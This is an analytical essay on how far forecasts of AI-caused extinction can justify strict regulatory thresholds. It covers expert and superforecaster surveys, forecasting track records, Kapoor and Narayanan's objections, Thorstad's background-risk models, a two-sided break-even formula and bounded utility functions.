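In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains, it brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Over four months and four stages of discussion, the rules rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

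| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, but the experts' upper quartile is 48 times their lower quartile. Months of paid argument changed few minds. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for experts in all the fields covered and 1% for superforecasters. Grace and colleagues (2024) found that AI researchers at large were about as worried as the tournament's experts, with the median respondent giving about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

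The newest comparable forecasts come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists answered in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. One scenario told them to assume slow progress, with AI in 2030 still only a capable assistant to human workers. The other assumed rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

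| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't extinction forecasts. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors, and most of the loss would fall on people now alive. A regulator who cares only about people now alive therefore has more reason to consider these figures than one who counts future lives.

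Comparing the two scenarios also gives some idea of what a decision might change, which a single probability of doom can't do. A reader commenting on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay explained the problem by comparing AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the danger an asteroid would pose if nobody tried to deflect it. There is no such baseline for AI, because people create the danger and companies already try to make their products controllable. In the LEAP survey, the probabilities under rapid and slow progress differ by eight percentage points by 2100. The event would kill at least 800 million people, so the difference amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths.

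No single threshold could produce that whole gap, because one regulator cannot turn a world of rapid progress into one of slow progress. A slower world would lose some of the benefits as well as the risks. Forecasters may also have imagined other differences between the two worlds, such as how well governments cope. Still, the gap is large enough to make a strict rule defensible without appealing to unborn people, if the rule could achieve even a modest part of it with acceptable downsides.

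Prominent researchers have lately given higher figures for extinction itself. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who puts the chance at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is evidence that they are worried, but not that they hold any particular probability, since one researcher might support a pause at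 1% and another only at 30%.

Small changes to a question can greatly change the answers. As titotal recounts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. For a regulator who counts only living people, the break-even probability is about 1 in 8,000. If these were estimates for a single system, that regulator would restrict it on the first answer and release it on the second. A regulator who counts 10^16 future lives would restrict it whichever answer was right.

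### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100, but many predictions about AI's abilities can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

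| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
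| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The LEAP panel expected faster progress in mathematics than the researchers in the last row did, but its forecasts were also too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Panellists also predicted the length of the software tasks, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of three to three and a half hours for all three groups. According to Todd, models had reached three hours in April.

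Some people expected AI to progress faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

Someone can underestimate progress without underestimating danger, because more capable systems might also be better controlled. But the LEAP experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress does, so anyone who agrees and now thinks rapid progress is more likely should raise their estimate of the risk. Someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% would put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%. Raising rapid progress to 60% would bring it to 6.8%. That change is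 substantial for a regulator concerned with living people but makes almost no difference to one whose threshold is 1 in 10 billion.

### Is one in a million Pascalian?

The risk from a particular system may be far below 1%, but people routinely take precautions against risks that small. An airliner's engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a crash on fewer than one in a million flights. Pilots still rehearse engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. The chance that a planet-killing asteroid hits the Earth is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers look for such asteroids.

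Wiblin makes a similar comparison with voting in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. Suppose one vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a national election, and the better party would be worth $1,000 to each of 60 million people. A vote for that party is then worth $6,000 to them in expectation. Few people think a voter who reasons this way has been tricked. Wiblin argues that work on existential risk has both a better chance of success and a larger payoff, so it would be odd to accept this reasoning for voting but reject it for existential risk.

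The reply succeeds against anyone who dismisses AI risk just because it is "only" one in 1,000 or one in a million. But aviation is a weaker parallel to AI than elections or asteroids are. With millions of flights a year, a one-in-a-million risk per flight would cause several crashes annually, so the precautions almost certainly save someone. Restricting one AI system over a one-in-a-million danger will almost certainly save nobody, and precautions in the election and asteroid cases are also likely to make no difference.

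The probabilities in these examples are all far higher than one in 10 billion, the level at which a regulator who counts 10^16 future lives would act. A risk can also deserve attention without justifying a ban. A pilot's briefing takes a few minutes, whereas the restriction in the earlier examples leads to a million deaths if it is a mistake. Whether a regulator should ignore probabilities below some cut-off is a separate question.

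Estimates of asteroid risk also have a solid basis. If astronomers calculated from their records that a new telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, it might be reasonable to accept even that number. A one-in-a-trillion figure invented for an AI system would deserve much less trust. A probability isn't Pascalian just because it is small, so a defender of strict thresholds has to explain where the numbers come from.

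### Kapoor and Narayanan's objection

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nobody can justify estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe well enough for governments to act on them. They think such forecasts should be backed by evidence, just as listeners would ask for evidence if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They know of only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic, and find that all three fail for AI catastrophe.

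One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Their estimates might differ by 20% depending on which drivers they use for comparison, which is accurate enough for their purposes. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

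Even plentiful data may not help much in estimating the probability of extinction. titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of three in a billion over the next 50 years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers another seven. If the pattern curved down very slightly, the probability would be at least 1,000 times lower.

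A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Scientists have done this for asteroids, using the frequency of small ones to work out how often large ones should arrive, and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on inventions and government decisions, for which no comparable theory exists. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI needs by assuming that it matches the brain's. Kapoor and Narayanan consider that assumption shaky, and the estimate doesn't address loss of control.

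That leaves personal judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan say the tournament's written explanations contain the same kind of speculation anyone might offer. One forecaster might imagine an AI cooling the planet to help its computers run faster, while another might expect it to leave for space. A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from their general views of the world.

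### Why a good record doesn't settle it

Kapoor and Narayanan object to the common practice of trusting forecasters who can't explain a number but have usually been right. They argue that a superb record of predicting elections wouldn't make anyone believe the same person's forecast of an alien landing. A record is also very weak evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events, because the usual scoring rules barely penalise overestimating them.

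The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 1% to an event with a true probability of one in a million gets a penalty of only 0.0001 when it doesn't happen, even though the forecast was 10,000 times too high. A sensible forecast of 50% on a coin toss gets a penalty of 0.25.

Kapoor and Narayanan imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take on the order of a trillion forecasts under the Brier score and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule.

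The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Kapoor and Narayanan infer that an unsure forecaster does best to report the high end of their range. They also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

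Their point about incentives is less damaging than it sounds. A regulator who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should use the average, about 0.5%, to calculate expected losses. The higher figure almost entirely determines that average, but using it isn't a mistake. If extinction happened, there would also be nobody left to score the forecasts that had called it unlikely.

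The tournament tried to avoid the long wait for results by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that this encourages people to cluster around published medians. The method can also confuse readers. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded one result because the question had asked what other panellists would say, not what respondents themselves believed.

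Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a state should not limit people's freedom based on such estimates, because the requirement of public justification applies to probabilities as well as values. A government that banned companies from releasing models for anyone to download would definitely leave those who benefit from the releases worse off, and would owe them a better reason than a guess. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

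Kapoor and Narayanan set out their current position with Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will limit the speed of its effects. They want society's resilience to become central to managing the risks. They accept that slowing the pace of change can give society valuable time, but criticise those who make slower capability growth the main safeguard. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests on long, messy tasks to get early warning of it. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

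### Does uncertainty favour doing nothing?

Another reader of the 2024 essay replied that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Kapoor and Narayanan write that such restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also have to be helpful if it is high.

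A regulator who refuses to give a number still has to decide. Anyone who approves a system on expected-value grounds is treating the probability of danger as lower than the break-even probability, whether or not they write it down. In the earlier example, counting only living people, the break-even probability is 1 in 8,000. A regulator who calls the risk "negligible" has made much the same judgement, but readers will interpret that word in different ways.

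Numbers can be useful without a clear set of past cases. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still saying there would be no invasion. The invasion began on 24 February. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that wars have happened before and AI takeovers haven't. They never objected to forecasting in general, and recommended predicting AI milestones because those predictions can be checked. But that advice creates a problem for their claim that superforecasters' estimates of extinction deserved more trust than AI experts', if either deserved any, because Todd's results show that superforecasters did worse at predicting AI progress.

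Kapoor and Narayanan also say that the burden of evidence is asymmetric. In their view, those who want to restrict freedom must defend their estimates against the charge that they are too high, while possible underestimates need no such scrutiny unless someone uses a low estimate to justify a restriction. That rule doesn't establish whether the estimates are too high, and it needs its own defence when a product endangers bystanders. Aircraft makers, for example, have to show that a new plane is safe before it carries passengers.

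Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about checking forecasts are most damaging to the strictest thresholds. By the formula behind their thought experiment, it would take about 10^40 predictions under the logarithmic score to expose a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in 10 billion. A regulator who restricts a system over a risk that small cannot show that the true probability isn't a thousand times smaller. But a regulator who restricts a system because it repeatedly helped testers work towards a pathogen can at least publish the test results, and the developer can try to reproduce them.

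## How large are the stakes, and do they all favour strict thresholds?

The figure of 10^16 future lives is based on the assumption that once humanity escapes a catastrophe, it will survive another billion years. But people who think AI could end the world this century often expect serious dangers in later centuries too. If they are right, a regulator who prevents extinction now may only postpone it by a few hundred years, which saves far fewer than 10^16 lives.

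The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, develops this idea in a series of models. He accepts expected value and total welfare for the sake of argument, but still concludes that reducing the risk of extinction is usually less valuable when that risk is higher.

### Saving one century at a time

In the simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

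v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v / r.

At a risk of 20% per century, that is five centuries' worth of value. Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, so that a 10% cut brings 20% down to 18%. The chance of survival rises by f × r, and the gain is

f × r × (v / r) = f × v.

Removing all of this century's risk is worth as much as one century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but makes the expected future shorter.

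Later centuries may be worth more than this one, since more people could live longer and better lives. If value grows linearly, this century is worth v, the next 2v and the one after that 3v. Getting through this century is then worth v / r², and the gain from cutting its risk by f is

f × r × (v / r²) = f × v / r.

At r = 20%, removing the whole risk is worth five times the value of this century, which is the most any intervention limited to this century can achieve. At r = 0.2%, the maximum is 500 times the value of this century. Someone who thinks the risk is 100 times higher should therefore value the same proportional cut 100 times less.

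The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk. Faster growth raises all the figures, but it also means that pessimism reduces them by even more.

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Cubic growth might occur if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed, though Thorstad doubts they would keep this up for long.

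A threshold depends heavily on L, the loss if a dangerous system gets through. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) recalculates the population estimates with a constant background risk. At a risk of 20% per century, Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate falls from 10^14 lives to 4 × 10^10. If a mistaken restriction loses one million lives, as before, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 40,000, which is only five times as strict as the rule that counts only people now alive.

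The Milky Way estimate falls from 10^36 to 4 × 10^25, which is still enormous. But the lower figure rests on the generous assumption that the galaxy is fully settled from the start. Light takes about 1,000 centuries to cross the galaxy, and with a 20% risk of extinction per century, humanity's chance of lasting that long is roughly 1 in 10^97.

### Will the danger pass?

All this assumes that the risk stays high. Many people who worry about extinction believe instead that humanity is in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. They think new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but that the risk will become very low if we survive the next few centuries.

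The hypothesis can restore astronomical stakes, but only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. The next table again shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, assuming no growth in value and a 20% risk per century until the danger passes.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
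| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

With 50 dangerous centuries, the later risk hardly matters, since humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving them.

Sagan hoped that our wisdom would catch up with our power, and Toby Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would govern less than seven times as many people as either country's government does now. The risk would have to fall by much more than a factor of seven.

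Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, this spending can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but points out that consumption causes the risk in the model, whereas people mostly fear new technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but people who fear extinction say societies have never done so.

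Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts existential risk over the next century at one in six overall, and at one in 10,000 from all natural causes. A colony on Mars probably wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

These replies leave the hypothesis unproven, but a longtermist doesn't need to prove it. A 1% credence in the bottom-left cell of the table contributes 1.6v, sixteen times the value of the same cut if the danger never ends. That is a fair use of expected value, but it again makes the stakes depend on a small credence in a vast future, so it won't persuade anyone who already objects to fanaticism.

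### More corrections to the arithmetic

If background risk is constant, reductions in existential risk that sound small can also be very hard to achieve. Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, given 10^16 future lives. Thorstad replies that this treats the risk over the next billion years as a single quantity that someone can reduce today. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be no more than about two in a million. Our generation can't achieve that alone, because millions of later generations would have to keep the risk just as low.

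Cost estimates for individual programmes can also change greatly with assumptions about risk. Thorstad examines a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because other disasters may kill the people the programme saves. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. By comparison, the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

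The number of future people depends on how many children people want as well as how many people the Earth can feed. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Adding 30 billion to the eight billion alive today gives a break-even probability of about 1 in 38,000. Nobody can predict birth rates for thousands of years, and digital minds might multiply quickly if their makers designed them to. But a regulator who uses the 10^16 figure should explain why people will fill the available space when they seem to be choosing smaller families.

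In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) adds three reasons why effects on the far future may rarely decide what is best. First, large effects often fade. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Second, possible good and bad effects may largely cancel out. Third, people choose among the few options they have thought of, which may not include the one that would do most for the distant future.

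Thorstad accepts that longtermism may still hold in some cases, such as the American programme to find large asteroids. The effects of extinction are permanent, and astronomers have long records and good physical models of impacts. An AI threshold is also meant to prevent something permanent. But there are no laws for predicting AI that are as reliable as those of planetary motion, so it is much harder to tell whether a restriction will make extinction less likely.

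### How caution can endanger the future

Thorstad leaves aside one argument for the time of perils, which is that advanced AI might end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Many people would find such an authority alarming, but if safe AI could end the danger in any way, delaying it would prolong the danger. Suppose causes other than AI carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe per century, or about 0.1% per year. A mistaken restriction that postponed safety by a year would then carry about a one-in-1,000 chance of losing the whole future.

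A delay might also do damage in other ways. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a pause could shift AI development to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could push the work into secret military projects. Enforcement might require controls that make society more totalitarian, and a temporary ban might become permanent. If hardware kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and his paper is about the interests of people now alive. Several of the outcomes would matter even more to someone who also counts future generations.

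Delay also loses potential lives, even if nothing goes wrong. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the stars in our supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support 10^23 biological humans. By his estimates, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if digital minds are included.

Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximise total welfare should concentrate on minimising existential risk, although this seems to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last for years or decades. If the settled future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, but one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth. Reducing the risk by that one point is therefore worth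 a delay of ten million years.

Under that conclusion, a regulator should choose whatever gives humanity the best chance of survival. That isn't necessarily a strict threshold, because a restriction could create more danger than it removes.

### A break-even formula with danger on both sides

The formula for the break-even probability used so far counts the lost future only when a regulator lets a dangerous system through. Let N be the value of that future, and let q be the additional chance of losing it if the regulator restricts a safe system. A false positive now costs C + qN, where C is the ordinary cost, such as delayed medicines. With N as the cost of a false negative, restriction is cheaper when

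p × N > (1 − p) × (C + qN),

which gives

p* = (C + qN) / (C + qN + N).

As N grows, C becomes irrelevant and p* tends to q / (1 + q), not to zero. With C at one million lives, the results are:

| Chance q that a false positive loses the future | N = 10^14 lives | N = 10^16 lives | N = 10^24 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10^18 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 909 million | 1 in 1 billion |
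| 1 in a million | 1 in 990,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1,001 |

In the bottom row, multiplying the number of future people by ten billion makes no visible difference. These people could be lost whichever mistake the regulator makes, so only the probability of losing them under each mistake matters.

At q = 0.1%, the threshold is eight times less strict than the earlier figure of 1 in 8,000 for a regulator who counts only living people. That comparison is slightly unfair, because a catastrophe caused by excessive caution might also kill everyone alive. If it did, the threshold for living people would be about 1 in 890, and the two regulators' thresholds, which earlier differed by a factor of more than a million, would be nearly the same.

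The formula still assumes that restricting a dangerous system removes all of its danger. If restriction removes only a tenth of the danger, because someone elsewhere builds a similar system, p* at q = 0.1% rises to about 1%. A regulator using the one-sided formula could ignore a factor of ten because N was so large, but in this formula a larger N can't make up for it.

### Can anyone estimate q?

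The 0.1% figure assumes that one mistake would delay a safer world by a full year. Restricting a single chatbot would almost certainly delay it by much less, but a small q can still matter. Ord's figure for natural risks comes to about one in a million per year. If a mistaken restriction postponed protection against those risks by only four days, q would be about 1 in 100 million. That is a hundred times the break-even probability of 1 in 10 billion that the one-sided formula gives for 10^16 lives.

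q could be much larger if a delay changes who builds the most powerful systems. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a restriction puts a less careful developer in the lead, and that this developer is two percentage points more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. That alone makes q 0.1%. Both inputs are guesses, but a regulator could investigate them by asking how far behind the rivals are and what precautions they take.

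The form of the restriction matters too. Bostrom thinks a leading developer can pause with relatively little danger, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, and a worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban proved a mistake. A requirement for stronger safeguards with a fixed review date should therefore have a lower q than an indefinite ban.

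Delaying even a harmless system may also make the future safer, because it gives researchers time to study how to control later ones. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the one-off danger of launching superintelligent AI with the background danger that builds up while people wait. If another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 95% to 96%, waiting is worthwhile unless the background risk for that year exceeds about 1%. Binder stresses that such estimates are very speculative, but was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

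If these benefits outweigh the dangers of delay, q is negative. At q = −0.1% and N = 10^16, a false positive gains ten trillion lives in expectation and loses only one million. Under the formula, the regulator should then restrict even a system they know to be safe. Nobody has measured q, but its sign could determine whether the regulator should restrict almost nothing or almost everything.

### If the sign is unknown

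Our actions may affect the distant future enormously, but we often can't tell whether the effects will be good or bad. Philosophers call this the cluelessness problem. Many longtermists hope that preventing extinction avoids it, since we can identify some present dangers and act against them. Thorstad doubts this, because the earlier calculations left out at least three important factors and may well have left out others.

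A regulator might respond by assuming that the unknown good and bad effects balance, and so setting q to zero. That brings back the one-sided formula and its very strict thresholds. But the balance has to be almost exact, as with the imagined rewards for refusing a mugger. With 10^16 lives at stake, an imbalance of one in 10 billion matters as much as the million lives in C. Not knowing which effects are larger is no evidence that they match so closely.

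The philosopher Chappell objects that arguments for cluelessness prove too much. They would imply, for example, that nobody can reasonably expect new paperclip factories to increase the number of paperclips, and their principles would rule out almost every contestable belief. This is a good reply to anyone who says we know nothing about the effects of preventing extinction. If a system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a regulator can reasonably believe that restricting it will improve humanity's prospects, even though the restriction will have unforeseeable side effects. That belief is much harder to justify if the chance is one in 10 billion, since the side effects could easily outweigh the danger.

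It may be more honest for the regulator to use a range for q. Suppose the evidence allows any value from −0.1% to 0.1%. If a system has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and restricting it would remove that danger, restriction is better at every value in the range. If the chance is one in a million, some values favour restriction and others favour release, however many future lives the regulator counts. The regulator then has to find evidence that narrows the range or decide on other grounds, such as the expected effects on people now alive.

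## Does putting a ceiling on value solve the problem?

Tiny probabilities dominate a threshold only because the loss they multiply can grow without limit. One remedy is to limit the loss. A bounded utility function is a measure of value with a ceiling that no outcome can exceed, however many lives it contains. A simple example is

u(N) = B × (1 − e^(−N/B)),

where N is the number of lives at stake, B is the ceiling and e is about 2.718. While N is far below B, each life counts almost in full, and as N grows each further life counts for less. With B at 10^11 (100 billion), a million lives count as 999,995 and eight billion as about 7.7 billion. A trillion lives count as just under 100 billion, and so do 10^45.

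To apply this to a threshold, let N be the number of lives lost if a dangerous system gets through, and use u(N) as L in the break-even formula. C stays at one million lives. If only the eight billion people now alive are lost, L is 7.69 billion and the break-even probability is about 1 in 7,700. If a vast future is lost too, L can't exceed 10^11, so the break-even probability never falls below about 1 in 100,000. The ceiling reduces the gap between the thresholds of the two regulators in the earlier examples, one counting living people and the other 10^16 future lives, from a factor of more than a million to a factor of 13.

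That result depends heavily on B. Raising the ceiling tenfold lowers the limit tenfold and hardly affects the threshold for living people.

| Ceiling B | Break-even probability if the 8 billion people alive are lost | Lowest possible break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10^11 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10^12 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10^14 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 100 million |
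| 10^16 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

The threshold in the bottom row is nearly as strict as it would be with no ceiling. This supports the warning in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that a very high ceiling can still give verdicts that seem fanatical.

A low enough ceiling deals with several of the earlier puzzles. The developer with an untestable story about a rival can no longer win the argument by pointing to how many people might settle the Milky Way. At a probability of one in a trillion, the expected loss is at most a tenth of a life, however large that population might be. The coin-flipping lottery that promised an infinite expected number of lives is now worth about as much as 37 lives for certain.

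### What a ceiling gives up

Near the ceiling, additional lives add almost no value. If B is 10^11, all the lives beyond the first three trillion are together worth less than a hundredth of one life. A regulator using the formula would prefer certainty of saving a trillion people to a 99.99% chance of saving 10^45. Beckstead and Thomas call this kind of preference timidity.

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) gives a case with even odds. If a coin lands heads, the first option creates a large number of happy lives and the second creates far more. If it lands tails, one person gets a headache under the first option and two people do under the second. When both populations are close to the ceiling, the extra happy lives can count for less than the extra headache, so a theory with a ceiling on value ranks the first option higher. This is harder to accept than a refusal to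 gamble on long odds, because no tiny probability is involved.

A defender can reply that the ceiling applies to decisions under risk, not to value itself. Beckstead and Thomas explain that expected utility theory allows this. Someone can believe that every happy life adds the same amount of good, yet be so averse to risk that their utility function levels off. The regulator then doesn't have to claim that the trillionth person matters less than the first. But the regulator would still make the same choices as under a ceiling on value, and reach the same verdict about the headache.

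Kosonen also proves that a bounded theory, combined with the view that a population is better if its total welfare is greater, sometimes ranks options higher when they are worse for some people and better for nobody. In a made-up example, two space colonies of 100 billion people each are in danger. The first plan saves one colony, chosen by a coin toss, so everyone has a 50% chance of survival. The second has a 70% chance of saving both colonies and otherwise saves neither. The formula values the first plan at 63 billion lives and the second at about 61 billion, so it ranks the first plan higher even though everyone is more likely to die under it. Some people will agree with this ranking because the first plan guarantees that somebody survives. But a safety regulator would still be in an awkward position telling the colonists that the plan they would all choose for themselves is the worse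 one.

### A ceiling on the loss or on the whole outcome?

The calculations above apply the ceiling to the lives lost through one decision. Decision theorists usually assign utilities to whole outcomes instead, which greatly changes the threshold.

Suppose N people will live from now on if humanity survives, including those alive today. Extinction then loses u(N) in value, while a mistaken restriction loses u(N) − u(N − 1 million). If N is well above B, total value is already near the ceiling, so a million deaths reduce it very little, while extinction still eliminates almost the full 10^11.

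| Lives if humanity survives | No ceiling | Ceiling on the loss | Ceiling on the whole outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 172,000 |
| 10^12 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| 3 × 10^12 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10^18 |

With 10^16 lives, the last column would show about 1 in 10^43,434. Here, a ceiling meant to loosen strict thresholds makes them far stricter than simple counting does. More generally, Tarsney points out that someone with a bounded utility function who expects a very good future will often prefer a tiny cut in extinction risk to a sure benefit, because the benefit would probably go to a world already so good that it adds little value.

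Uncertainty about the future makes this result less extreme. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will live after the present eight billion, and a 90% chance of 10^16 lives, the break-even probability is about 1 in 980,000. Oddly, though, the million deaths caused by a mistaken restriction count almost entirely because humanity might have no future anyway. If the regulator became sure that humanity would flourish, those deaths would count for almost nothing.

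A regulator could avoid this by applying the ceiling to the loss from each decision. Beckstead and Thomas mention the idea of judging options by the difference they make, and cite objections to it. One difficulty is that the result depends on what counts as one decision. A trillion lives lost through a single approval would count as about 100 billion, but the same loss spread evenly over 1,000 approvals would count as 995 billion. An agency could therefore make the same expected losses look smaller by approving systems in batches.

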